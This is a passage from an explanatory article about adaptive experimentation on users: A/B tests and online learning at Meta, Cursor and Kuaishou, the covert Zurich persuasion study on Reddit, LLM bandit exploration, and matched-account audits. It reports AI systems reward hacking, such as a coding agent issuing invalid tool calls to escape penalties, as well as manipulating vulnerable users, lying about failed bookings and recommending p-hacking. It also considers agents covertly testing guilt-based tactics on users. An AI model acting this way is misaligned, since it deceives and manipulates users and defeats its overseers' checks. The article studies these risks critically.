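The seven-day test measures breadth and depth. Breadth is the share of periods in the week in which a user engaged at all, averaged over all users, so it resembles the companion app's return rate. Depth is the average total engagement among users who engaged at least once. Depth alone can mislead because a version that drove away the lightest users would raise this average.

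Seven of the eight versions raised both measures, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth. Version 11 raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%, and version 14 raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%. An 8.8% gain would lift the companion app's return rate from 40% to 43.5%. An A/B test would need about 3,100 users per arm to detect that increase, which would take three days of traffic instead of ten.

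Each version was tested against the one then in use, so the gains could build on one another. Total engagement rose strongly over the nine months after launch, but Nie and colleagues warn that model updates do not explain all of the growth. Some of the gains came from pictures rather than better conversation. Letting users ask a character for pictures raised breadth by 1.7%, and the next version, in which characters also sent pictures without being asked, added another 2.1%.

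Gains are much smaller on a product that its owner has already tuned for years. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has 400 million daily users across its main app and a lighter version called Kuaishou Lite. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a one-week test in which a new recommendation system served 5% of traffic. Time spent rose by 0.467% on the main app and 0.741% on Lite. These gains combine the effects of a new model architecture and of learning from users' reactions.

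For someone who spends an hour a day on the app, a 0.467% gain is about 17 extra seconds a day. If all 400 million people spent an hour a day, it would add about 1.9 million hours every day. The company therefore has good reason to want a change that a user could not notice. A small company could not measure a gain of this size, because the companion app would need about three years of traffic to detect a relative gain of 0.467% in its return rate.

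### Why the learning needs live users

Models learn more from users' responses to their current behaviour than from older conversations, so even a company with years of logs can gain from trying new behaviour on users. Nie and colleagues trained the same starting model twice, once on conversations with the latest version and once on conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, the model trained on the recent conversations had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth than the other.

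Kuaishou's engineers first trained their new system on users' reactions to videos that an older system had chosen. Users spent more time in the app but wrote about 5% fewer comments. When the engineers included reactions to videos the new system had chosen, comments rose by 5% to 6% instead, with about the same amount of training data.

The underlying problem is that each update changes what a model tends to do, so older data describe the behaviour of a model that is no longer in use. Cursor, the coding company, has built its training around this fact. One of its products, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which she can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one she rejects, and zero when Tab shows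 nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets more reward by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. It learns from users' responses which suggestions meet this threshold. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next one.

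The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, but programmers accepted a 28% higher share of them, so the total number accepted stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01).

Composer, Cursor's coding assistant, has a slower loop because its tasks are longer. In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from users' sessions and turns people's reactions into rewards. It then adjusts the model, checks it against standard tests and releases it, as often as every five hours. A programmer could use three versions in an eight-hour day without changing any setting. Jackson and colleagues report A/B tests of Composer 1.5 in which 2.28% more of the assistant's edits stayed in users' code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The delay before an answer also fell by 10.3%, which may partly explain the drop in dissatisfied messages. Jackson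 and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error.

### What the reward leaves out

Composer learned to raise its reward in a way its designers did not intend, which engineers call reward hacking. It reads files and runs programs by issuing commands called tool calls, and Cursor had been discarding any training example with an invalid call. Composer learned to issue an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, because the failure would then not count against it. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

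Composer's other trick was to avoid risky edits by asking questions, which was harder to recognise because good assistants also ask questions. The reward was flawed because it never began to favour editing again, however rarely the model edited. Jackson and colleagues say the rate of editing would have dropped steeply without a correction.

Meta's version 12 failed because its training relied too heavily on the reward model. Before each release, Meta uses the reward model to compare replies from the new version and the old one. A win rate of 50% means no change, and successful versions usually won between 50% and 65% of comparisons. Version 12 won 70.7% on messages from users but only 43.7% on messages from Meta's internal testing. In the live test, breadth rose by only 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%.

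Nie and colleagues conclude that the training had pushed version 12 towards kinds of reply that the reward model could not judge reliably. Engagingness is hard to judge in any case, and in one of their experiments the trained reward models matched the annotators' choice only 71% to 73% of the time, even on pairs where all three annotators had agreed. Emoji use had also jumped in versions 11 and 12. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning, though it derived that rule from eight releases and one clear failure.

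Removing the reward for an unwanted behavior does not always stop the behavior. Nie and colleagues deleted all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so emojis could not raise the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model was imitating the style of earlier messages in each conversation.

The A/B test exposed version 12 because the failure affected engagement, which Meta was measuring. A test does not reveal a problem when a model improves on the measured response but gets worse in other ways. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, deliberately created this situation with Meta's general assistant. Users can give a reply a heart, called a "love" reaction, but do so for only about one reply in a thousand. People who gave more hearts on their first day were also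 more likely to be using the assistant in the second week, so hearts looked like a reasonable sign of satisfaction.

The researchers trained a model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts measured in A/B tests, so Meta could reject a weak version before any user saw it. The researchers then trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in how much weight training gave to predicted hearts, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

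| Version | Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts per million replies | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 1,000 | None | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% in the moderate version and 28% in the aggressive one. The 28% gain is well beyond chance, but the 9.7% gain is less certain. Its 95% confidence interval, 0.7% to 18.7%, assumes that prompts are independent. One user can send many prompts, so the real interval is wider and may include zero.

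The "bye" column shows an unintended side effect. People often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average reply to have one. The aggressive version began to end conversations before the user had finished. It wished one user a good rest of their Saturday, and when the user typed "ok", it said goodbye. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Han and colleagues found these changes by reading the replies, because the number of hearts alone would not have revealed them.

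A companion app that rewarded replies to its goodbye would instead push its model towards keeping people from leaving. The largest increases in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, which are the main uses of a companion app.

The April 2025 update that made ChatGPT too flattering, which OpenAI withdrew within days, had a similar cause. OpenAI said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had been holding flattery in check. Its automated test results looked good, but none of the tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI later called its decision to launch the model "the wrong call".

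Such ratings may favour flattery partly because of when users give them. In Meta's data, Nie and colleagues found that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when both sides are exchanging thanks and compliments, so a model that learns to predict thumbs-ups learns to score compliments highly. Since that finding and the failure of version 12, Meta has used predicted thumbs-ups only to help choose training examples, not as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

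Tests sometimes harm people outside them. Kuaishou ran a separate trial in which its new system handled all requests from 1% of traffic. Likes, follows, comments and shares rose by between 9.6% and 29.2%, but views of "cold-start" videos, which are so new that the system has little data on them, fell by 44.7% on the main app and 36.7% on Lite. A survey of viewers could have missed this harm because it fell on the people who had made the videos.

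### Changing people's minds

A system can also treat a change of opinion as its reward. The best-known field test of this is the University of Zurich's covert study on Reddit, which the researchers summarize in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Success meant earning a "delta", the marker for a changed mind on the forum r/ChangeMyView. The researchers' software discarded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned the rest to three conditions, balanced by topic and readability. A team member checked each reply for harmful content, and an account posted it after a random delay, usually under an hour.

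| Condition | What the reply was based on | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post alone | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Personalised | The post and the author's inferred gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Community-aligned | The post, using a model tuned on past comments that had earned deltas | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
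| Ordinary users | Whatever people chose to write | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

On these figures, the AI accounts persuaded people three to six times as often as ordinary users did. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas for the whole experiment, a success rate of 7.7%. That is nearly three times the human rate but less than half the rate in the two best conditions.

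Deleted posts may explain much of the difference. The researchers left 583 of the 1,061 posts out of their summary because they were later deleted. If posters who had not changed their minds were more likely to lose interest and delete their posts, leaving those posts out would make the AI look more persuasive. The comparison with people is fair only if the human figure also leaves out deleted posts.

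The study also lacked a randomly assigned group of human writers. Ordinary users choose which posts to answer, and they may answer late, when others have already made the best points. The researchers adjusted for timing, and their results held. But each AI reply was also selected from sixteen drafts, and few people write that many for a Reddit comment. AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces the announcement by the forum's moderators, who object that the team mixed several models and switched during the study from arguments based on values to personalised ones.

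The conditions are hard to compare even with each other. The personalised replies did 1.2 percentage points better than the generic ones, with about 160 posts in each condition. Detecting a difference that small takes about 16,000 posts per condition by the rule of thumb for A/B tests, so the study can't show whether profiling people helped. It is also unclear why the community-aligned replies did poorly. They came from a single tuned model, whereas the other conditions drew on three models. Learning from past successes may have made the replies worse, or the other models may have been better at arguing.

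Many replies also relied on invented identities or experiences. One account claimed to have worked as a surrogate mother to argue against a ban on paid surrogacy. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the surviving comments and found a first-person claim to some identity in 43% of them. About 65% appealed to personal experience and 75% to outside sources. Earlier research on the same forum found that most human counter-arguments made no claim to authority of any kind. Some of the AI's advantage may therefore have come from lying. The public data do not show which condition each comment belonged to, so nobody can check whether comments with invented stories did better than others in the same condition.

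According to the researchers, no user suggested that an AI had written the comments. However, Reddit had removed some of the accounts for breaking its terms of service.

The Zurich system did not adapt to its own results, but it collected the data it would have needed to do so. An A/B test needs about 300 posts per condition to distinguish true rates of 17% and 9%, compared with 9,600 users per arm for the two closing lines. An adaptive version could have dropped the weakest condition well before the end of the study. Differences in persuasion can be much larger than differences in return visits, so a system may need far fewer people to detect them.

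*AI can change political opinions* (Petrova, 2025) describes two later, larger studies of what makes chatbots persuasive, one by Hackenburg and colleagues in *Science* and one by another team in *Nature*. Chatbots changed people's views of candidates and policies, often by more than television advertisements do. They did this mainly by giving people a lot of information, some of it made up, rather than by tailoring arguments to each person. This is consistent with the small difference between the personalised and generic replies on Reddit. It also suggests that the same few techniques would work on most people, so a company that rewarded persuasion could make its chatbot much more persuasive by pooling what it learned across users, without profiling individuals.

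*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the *Nature* study, adds that about a third of the effect remained a month later. A delta on Reddit records only what someone was willing to concede at the time, so the Zurich figures are not evidence of lasting changes of opinion.

### Whether a more engaging product is a better one

Meta, Cursor, OpenAI and Kuaishou all used pooled learning, which can reasonably be defended. People return to things that are useful or enjoyable, and a company that tests its product finds out what users prefer instead of guessing. Jackson and colleagues go further and argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition. They add that a model can exploit a simulated test more easily than it can fool people with work to do, so each reward hack soon shows up as a problem the company can fix.

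Some of the evidence supports them. A programmer who sees a fifth fewer suggestions and accepts as many as before has a better tool. Meta's characters also improved in ways that hardly anyone would object to. In Meta's tests, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Needless refusals fell from over 20% to under 5% across the 15 versions. On a set of difficult cases, Meta cut the rate at which the model answered Hindi speakers in the wrong language from 75% to 1.5%. Any of these changes could bring people back more often.

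It is less clear that experiments on the public caused the improvement. Violations of a character's instructions had already fallen to 7.5% by version 7, the last before the public launch. Nie and colleagues attribute that earlier drop to their annotators, who marked the violations and rewrote the replies. A company can pay people to do this work with their full knowledge.

The argument that a higher reward means a better model also depends on the reward capturing what users want. This is more plausible for code than for companionship. A programmer can run the code and has reason to delete it if it fails, so an edit she keeps is fairly good evidence that it helped her. A return visit to the companion app is weaker evidence, because a user may come back out of guilt rather than enjoyment.

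People can also spend more time in an app without a similar increase in their wish to return. On Kuaishou Lite, time in the app rose by 0.741%, while the company's measure of seven-day retention rose by only 0.034%. People who wanted the product more might be expected to come back more often as well as stay longer, although a one-week test leaves little time for that to happen.

The company behind the companion app could also ask a random sample of users, a week later, whether they were glad they had stayed. If line B raised return visits but lowered the share who were glad, the company would have to decide which result mattered more. OpenAI made a similar decision after its April update, when it promised to block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even if the A/B tests look good. It also promised to let volunteers test some new versions first.

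## Whether an AI agent could run the experiments itself

At Meta, Cursor and Kuaishou, people decided to run the tests, chose the reward and built the system that learned from it. An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, often using tools such as a web browser or a program for running code. To run such tests on its own, an agent would need a way to vary its behaviour, a reward it can observe, a memory of which behaviour led to which reward, and enough users to learn from.

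### What the agent would need

Chatbots already vary their behaviour because they choose their words partly at random. This variation makes a poor experiment, since an agent's goodbyes would differ in many small ways and it couldn't tell which difference brought a user back. It would do better to choose at random between two fixed closing lines, as in an A/B test. It could run code to get a random number or, if it can't run code, use one line on even dates and the other on odd dates.

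The reward is harder to get, because a model receives only the text the app passes to it. The companion app's model can detect whether a user answers its goodbye, but it can detect whether she returns the next day only if the app gives it the dates of their conversations.

Memory also depends on the app. A model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, normally stay fixed while it talks to people, so it keeps nothing from a conversation unless the app saves something and shows it to the model later. For an experiment, the saved text must include what the agent said and what the user did next. An ordinary dated chat history includes both. A company that adds memory so that its chatbot can recall the name of a user's dog may therefore also supply the data for experiments.

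The number of people the agent can learn from depends on how the app organises that memory. If the app keeps a separate history for each user, the agent has only one person's responses, but if all its conversations feed one set of notes, it has 2,000 a day. The operator therefore largely controls the reward, the memory and the number of people, but may provide them for reasons unrelated to experiments.

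### Agents that experiment because a company asked them to

When a company provides everything on this list, an agent can already do most of the work. Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A/B Agent*, describe a system that tunes the recommendations in Kuaishou's short-video shopping service. It works in rounds:

1. The agent searches records of past experiments, which it has sorted by part of the app, stage of the recommendation process and goal.
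2. It writes a new strategy with specific settings. Five other agents score the strategy on qualities such as correctness and feasibility, and the first agent revises it.
3. After automatic checks and a human review, 10% of live traffic gets the new strategy, while a control group of the same size does not.
4. The agent compares the results with those of earlier rounds. It then adjusts the settings or, if progress has stalled, tries a different idea.
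5. It adds the results to its records, including the failures.

To compare rounds, the agent gives each one a score:

U = Σ w × (change in core metric) − λ Σ w × (fall in guardrail metric)

The core metrics are those the company wants to raise, such as sales, and the guardrails are those it wants to keep from falling, such as watch time. Each w is a metric's weight, and λ sets how heavily a fall in a guardrail counts. A rise in a guardrail doesn't affect the score. The agent discounts uncertain changes.

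The agent completed five rounds in eight days. Kuaishou's experts, working on the same problem, went through ten rounds in 14 days.

| Strategy | Length of test | Change in sales value | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, round 1 | 1 day | +1.1% | −3.4% to +5.6% |
| Agent, round 2 | 1 day | +2.6% | +0.2% to +4.9% |
| Agent, round 3 | 2 days | +2.9% | +0.4% to +5.4% |
| Agent, round 4 | 2 days | +3.3% | +1.4% to +5.1% |
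| Agent, round 5 | 2 days | +4.8% | +2.4% to +7.3% |
| Experts, final version | 14 days for all ten rounds | +2.7% | −0.2% to +5.6% |

The agent's speed is better established than the size of its gain. The intervals for its best strategy and the experts' strategy overlap widely. If they are 95% intervals from independent tests, the agent's lead of 2.2 points has a margin of error of about 3.8 points, so the experts' strategy may have been just as good. The agent's rounds were also far shorter than the week that Kohavi and Longbotham recommend, so novelty effects and differences between weekdays and weekends are more likely to have distorted its results.

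The two strategies may also have worked differently. The number of orders rose by 1.1% with the agent's final strategy and by 2.3% with the experts'. Most of the agent's gain therefore seems to have come from shoppers spending more per order, and none of the four guardrails measured whether shoppers were glad to have spent more.

People could stop a strategy that put the system at risk, but they did not change the agent's strategies or judge whether they would work. The company also supplied the goal and the records of past experiments. Without those records, the quality of the agent's proposals, as scored by another language model, fell by 21%. Such scores correlated with live test results at 0.67, which suggests that a model can discard many weak ideas before any user sees them.

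Meta has given its own assistant much less freedom. Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* that it helps staff retrieve, check and diagnose experiment results, but staff decide whether to launch. The model chooses which analyses to run, and ordinary code computes every number in its formal reports. The team had hoped to automate decisions and even to have the assistant come up with new things to test. Staff mostly wanted simpler help, and 45% of their requests were for results and basic analysis.

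One problem they describe, p-hacking, would be worse without supervision. P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. The assistant recommended it in a number of sessions, for example by suggesting that experimenters leave out days with unfavourable readings. Some experimenters asked for this kind of help, including one who asked whether the result was significant in any seven-day period. Such searches once took an analyst hours, but the assistant does them in seconds. Meta now audits completed sessions for such requests and wants teams to base launch decisions on criteria they fixed in advance. An agent that ran its own trials would be both experimenter and analyst, with nobody to hold it to a plan, and could easily adopt a closing line that had only looked better by chance.

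### How well models explore without help

An agent that ran its own trials would also have to decide when to explore. Researchers test this by describing a bandit problem to a language model in words. The prompt lists how each option has done so far, the model picks one, and the results are updated for the next choice. The model's weights stay fixed, so it learns only from the text in the prompt.

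Older models often explored only when told to. Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration with Foundation Models*, told GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two early Gemini models to maximise their reward, either by pulling the arm with the highest probability of success or by finding out which arm that was. Models given the first instruction often settled early on an inferior arm. The second instruction helped, and with it GPT-4 did about as well as standard bandit algorithms when the success rates of two arms differed by at least 40 percentage points. It struggled when they differed by 20 points, which is still ten times the gap between lines A and B.

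*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) identifies three failures in Google's Gemma 2 models. The models kept choosing the option that had done best so far, repeated the most frequent choice in their history even if it had done badly, and failed to carry out strategies they could describe correctly. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) reports that, in a task with four options whose payoffs changed over time, models explored more than people at the start and less towards the end. A companion app that behaved this way would be slow to detect that its users had tired of a line it kept using.

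GPT-5 still tended to settle early. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, had a model pass arithmetic questions to one of two other models, which answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time. The instructions said that an option with few attempts might be underexplored, but in 30 runs of 50 rounds each, GPT-5, GPT-4 and a small Qwen model usually gave nearly all the questions to one of the two, sometimes the worse one. By the rule of thumb for A/B tests, telling 60% from 50% reliably takes about 400 trials per option, so no method could reliably identify the better one after 50 rounds. The mistake of the models doing the choosing was to stop testing the alternative on so little evidence.

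The wording of the options can also mislead a model. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, gave the same three options different names and scored each model's regret from 0, for always choosing the best option, to 1, for always choosing the worst. With meaningless names such as "f4tjo5", Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 0.15, the same as a UCB algorithm. When it had to recommend clothes and the names pointed towards the wrong items, it scored 0.56. In the clothing task, OLMo 3.1 chose the worst option every time when that option was labelled "Highest", and so scored 1.00.

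This matters for the companion app because its variants are made entirely of words. A model that predicts warmth will bring people back may never try a colder line. That saves many trials if the prediction is right, but a wrong prediction may go uncorrected. Austin and colleagues found that models explored much more when the rewards were negative numbers, so an agent might try more lines if the operator has it count lost users instead of returning ones.

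Extended reasoning helps models more with interpreting evidence than with gathering it. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others show red 50% of the time. The player presses buttons between 2 and 15 times, then names the unusual one. A perfect player would succeed in 68% of games. People succeeded in about 61%, and the best models, including GPT-5 mini, did about as well. Extended reasoning cut the models' losses from wrong conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but cut their losses from pressing the wrong buttons by only 3.0. Every model chose which buttons to press less well than people did.

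Newer models can explore well in some settings. *ExplorationBench* (2026) includes a small programming language with a misleading manual. Models write test programs over four rounds to discover the real rules, then solve 70 new tasks without running anything. In the best of three runs, Claude Opus 5 went from 3.8% of the tasks before exploring to 89.0% afterwards, and GPT-5.6 Sol went from 11.0% to 88.1%. Choosing their own tests helped, since nine of the ten models did worse when the researchers replayed the tests from a model's best run instead of letting it choose.

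However, the results varied widely between runs, and Claude Opus 5 reached only 49.0% in its worst run. People are also harder to learn about than this language. A program in it always gives the same output, so one test can settle a question, but a single return visit is almost no evidence of whether a closing line brings users back.

An agent can avoid much of this difficulty by leaving the choice of arm to an algorithm. Choi and colleagues tried this with the small Qwen model and two options that succeeded 60% and 40% of the time. Without help, the model was mostly choosing the worse option by the end in 50% of runs. Including the UCB formula in the instructions reduced this to 23%, and using a calculator to work out the scores reduced it to zero. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) describes a method in which the language model proposes the options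 and a standard bandit algorithm tests them, which did far better than a method without a language model. Chen, Lv and Xie (2026) review more than 100 papers that combine language models and bandit algorithms in *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits*.

Thompson sampling takes only a few lines of code, so poor exploration is much less of an obstacle for an agent that can write a program and save the results than for a chatbot that can only talk.

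### Learning what works without planning a test

An agent may also drift towards whatever gets a response without setting up any comparison. In 2024 Pan and others studied agents that revise social media posts after seeing how much engagement earlier ones received. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that an agent working from its own earlier outputs may become more toxic to gain engagement. The model reads each post and its result before writing the next one, so if a sharp post does well, the next may be sharper. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking because it happens without any change to the model's weights.

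The same could happen in the companion app if it showed the model its recent goodbye messages, noted which users had returned, and asked for a better message. If the users didn't know about this loop, it would count as covert adaptive experimentation. The experiment would be crude without random assignment, but it could still change what users hear.

Later models have the same weakness, at least in programming. In *COBALT* (2026), models revised their code after feedback from faulty tests. Even the latest models of early 2026 often exploited the feedback and moved away from what the task required. Extra training on such cases reduced the problem but did not remove it.

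In Williams and Carroll's 2024 study, by contrast, models learned through training to manipulate the 2% of simulated users who were vulnerable. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs again. Most users rewarded sound advice, but the vulnerable ones rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them.

The model told the two groups apart by cues in each user's background. These typically suggested that vulnerable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but Williams and Carroll found that the model could learn to target them even without such hints. Safety training helped less than they had expected, and harmful behaviour persisted even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data. In another setting, the model learned to claim that a failed booking had succeeded. When a second model removed harmful conversations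 from the training data, the lying stopped, but the model learned to talk users out of making the booking.

These models did not plan experiments, because their learning happened in the training loop. Once training stopped, a model that encouraged only vulnerable users would no longer be learning from their responses, so it would be personalising its replies rather than experimenting. The models were also small by current standards, with 2 to 27 billion weights.

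More recent work suggests that it matters where a system stores what it has learned. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, used a program that raises a model's reward by rewriting its instructions without changing its weights. When the reward had a loophole, the rewritten instructions described in plain language how to exploit it. The researchers could delete those passages and keep most of the legitimate improvement. An agent that wrote notes such as "she stays longer if I sound hurt" would leave its operator a similar record. However, the program had no incentive to hide what it found, and an agent's notes may be vaguer or omit the tactic.

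### How many conversations it takes

An agent that learns from one person at a time has very little data. The A/B test of lines A and B needs 19,200 conversations because the lines differ by only two points. Detecting a larger difference takes far fewer. If line A brought a particular user back 40% of the time and another line brought her back 70% of the time, the variance at the average return rate would be 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475, and the usual formula would give 16 × 0.2475 / 0.3² = 44 conversations per arm.

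The user returns the next day only about half the time, so the table assumes that she has one conversation every two days. It compares that rate with the app's total of 2,000 conversations a day.

| Return rates | Conversations needed | From one user | From all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 42% | 19,200 | 105 years | 10 days |
| 40% and 50% | About 800 | More than 4 years | 10 hours |
| 40% and 70% | 88 | 6 months | 1 hour |

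The times for all users leave out the extra day it takes to see who returns. The times for one user are probably too short, because her conversations are not independent. A line that made her feel guilty on Monday may still affect her on Wednesday, when she hears the other line, and a good or bad month can affect every result from that month.

However, an agent doesn't need as much proof as a company would want. Suppose it tries each line ten times on one user, which takes about 40 days, and keeps whichever did better. If the true rates are 40% and 70%, the better line will be ahead 88% of the time, tied 7% of the time and behind 5% of the time. If the rates are 40% and 42%, its choice will be little better than a coin toss. An agent with one user can therefore learn only which things affect her strongly.

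Despite this limit, an agent could still learn the tactics that matter most. Some of the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues studied had far larger effects than the difference between lines A and B. If a user answered a plain goodbye 10% of the time but an offer of a selfie 60% of the time, about 15 trials of each would be enough to detect the difference, and each result would arrive within minutes. Learning from a single user is therefore much more likely to pick up a manipulative line with a strong effect than a slight improvement in wording.

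Sharing memory between instances, the copies of a model that talk to different users at the same time, would remove most of the shortage. If every instance wrote its results to one set of notes and read them before each goodbye, the app could find a 30-point difference with an hour of traffic and a day of waiting. This pooled learning would not require any instance to plan the whole experiment. One could record that a question about the user's family had worked well, and others could try it and add their results. An operator can prevent this by keeping each user's memory separate, which also protects users' privacy.

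A developer can also place a bandit algorithm around an agent and run a separate one for every user. Jin, Zhang and colleagues built such a system, called FABLE (*Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models*, 2026). For each request, FABLE chooses how the agent should use its memory, gather information and respond. It turns the choice into instructions for the agent, observes a single score for the result, and updates its estimates with Thompson sampling. FABLE needs no access to the agent's weights, so a company could put it around a rented model.

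FABLE reduces the number of trials by sharing evidence between similar choices. Three settings for each of the three decisions would give 27 combinations, and one user might never provide enough feedback to test them all. But if she dislikes a needless question in one combination, FABLE also lowers its estimates for other combinations that include such a question. It can also start from her stated preferences and revise its estimates if her reactions don't match them.

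On a benchmark with simulated preferences, FABLE raised the agent's reward by 0.077 and its score for suiting answer length to the user by 0.281, but did not clearly change how often the agent completed the task. FABLE learns about each user independently. Jin and colleagues also mention partial pooling, which starts from what many users have in common and adjusts for the individual when each person provides little data. An app could use this method to make a good first guess about a newcomer from other people's responses.

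A developer could build a system like this for harmless reasons and tell users about it. FABLE also removes forbidden actions before it explores, so an operator could exclude guilt and other unwanted tactics. But a user who saw only the agent's replies would have no obvious way to tell that an algorithm was testing tactics on her.

Arguably, an agent should sometimes experiment to serve its user well. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers an observer who sees only which options a person chooses. It proves that someone who misjudges her experiences in a fixed way can make the same choices as an unbiased person whose options really are as good as she judges hers to be, so more observation would not tell them apart. The bias may be confirmation bias, where people discount evidence against what they already believe. In that case, the observer can expose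 it by making an option fail several times in a row, because a biased person will keep choosing the option after an unbiased person would have given it up.

Biechy and colleagues conclude that systems may have to intervene to learn what people really want. Their proof covers an idealised user, and the test does not work for every bias. Still, the proof shows that an agent could have a reason to experiment on a user other than keeping her engaged. If the agent made her options fail without telling her, the experiment would still be covert.

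### Whether a deployed model has done this unasked

In all of these studies, people set up the learning. Kuaishou assigned its agent the experiments, Williams and Carroll built the training loop, and Jin and colleagues wrote the algorithm that tests each user's preferences. None of them documents a deployed model that started running hidden tests on users on its own initiative. The researchers were not looking for one, so the studies are weak evidence that this has never happened.

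An agent has all it needs to experiment on its users if it can run code, keeps dated notes about them and has instructions to keep them coming back. It is still unknown how often such an agent would start testing people without being asked. To find out, researchers could give an agent these tools and a goal that doesn't mention experiments, then count how often it deliberately varies its behaviour and records the results.

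## Audits that compare what matched users are shown

Two users of the companion app who hear different closing lines could discover the experiment by comparing what they heard, if they could rule out other reasons for the difference. Audits with matched accounts try to rule out those reasons in advance. Auditors can use this method without access to the company's systems, whether the company set up the test or an AI agent started it.

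### The basic design

An auditor opens several accounts and makes them alike in everything the operator might respond to, such as device, language, location, stated age and past activity. All the accounts then send the same request at the same moment. If the results differ, the cause is probably an experiment, a staged roll-out or chance variation in the output. Personalisation is unlikely because the app has no known difference to act on, and an update that reaches everyone at once can't explain a difference between accounts.

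Researchers who study personalisation use almost the same design but change one attribute. To find out whether an app treats older people differently, they might compare an account that gives its owner's age as 60 with one that gives it as 25. Someone looking for a hidden experiment keeps every attribute the same, because an app that assigns closing lines by hashing account numbers can show different lines to otherwise identical accounts.

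Both kinds of audit need to measure how much results vary by chance. They do this with twin controls, which are two accounts that have the same profile and do exactly the same things, so the difference between their results is noise. In a study of age, the older account has to differ from a control by more than the twins differ from each other to count as evidence that age affects the results.

A difference between matched accounts could come from an experiment or from noise, and repeating the request helps to tell which. Suppose the auditor says goodbye to a companion app ten times from each of two accounts, and one account always gets line A while the other always gets line B. If the app tossed a coin at every goodbye, this would happen about once in 500,000 audits, so the app has almost certainly assigned each account a fixed line. If both accounts get a mixture, the auditor learns much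 less, because the app may be randomising at every goodbye or the model may just be varying its wording.

If a system splits users evenly between two versions, two accounts land in the same group half the time, so an auditor needs more than two accounts. The number needed depends on what share of users get the rarer version.

| Share of users who get the rarer line | Accounts needed for a 95% chance of seeing both lines |
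|---|---|
| 50% | 6 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

The audit gets harder as a bandit algorithm learns. If the app ran Thompson sampling on the two closing lines, six accounts would be enough on the first day, when each line goes to half of users. By the tenth day, line A would reach only about 2% of users, and the auditor would need 149 accounts. With a UCB algorithm that updates once a night, no number of accounts would be enough, because all users get the same line at any given time.

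### The Instacart investigation

One well-documented audit tested whether Instacart, an American service for ordering groceries from local stores, showed people different prices for the same item. In 2022 Instacart had bought Eversight, a company whose software runs experiments on prices. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes the audit, which that think tank carried out with the consumer organisation Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union.

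Researchers ran five tests in September 2025 at three Safeway supermarkets and two Target stores, with 437 volunteers in all. In four of the tests the volunteers joined a video call, and in the fifth they sat together in a conference room about a mile from the store. The researchers helped them add the same 18 to 20 products to their baskets at the same time. The volunteers chose pickup or gave the store's address for delivery, so that delivery costs could not affect the prices. They then took screenshots and left without buying anything.

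Many volunteers sent incomplete screenshots or picked the wrong size of a product, so the analysis covers only 193 of them. Among these shoppers, 74% of the products appeared at more than one price, and some at five. At one Safeway in Washington, D.C., a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79. Where prices varied, the highest was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. Basket totals differed by about 7%.

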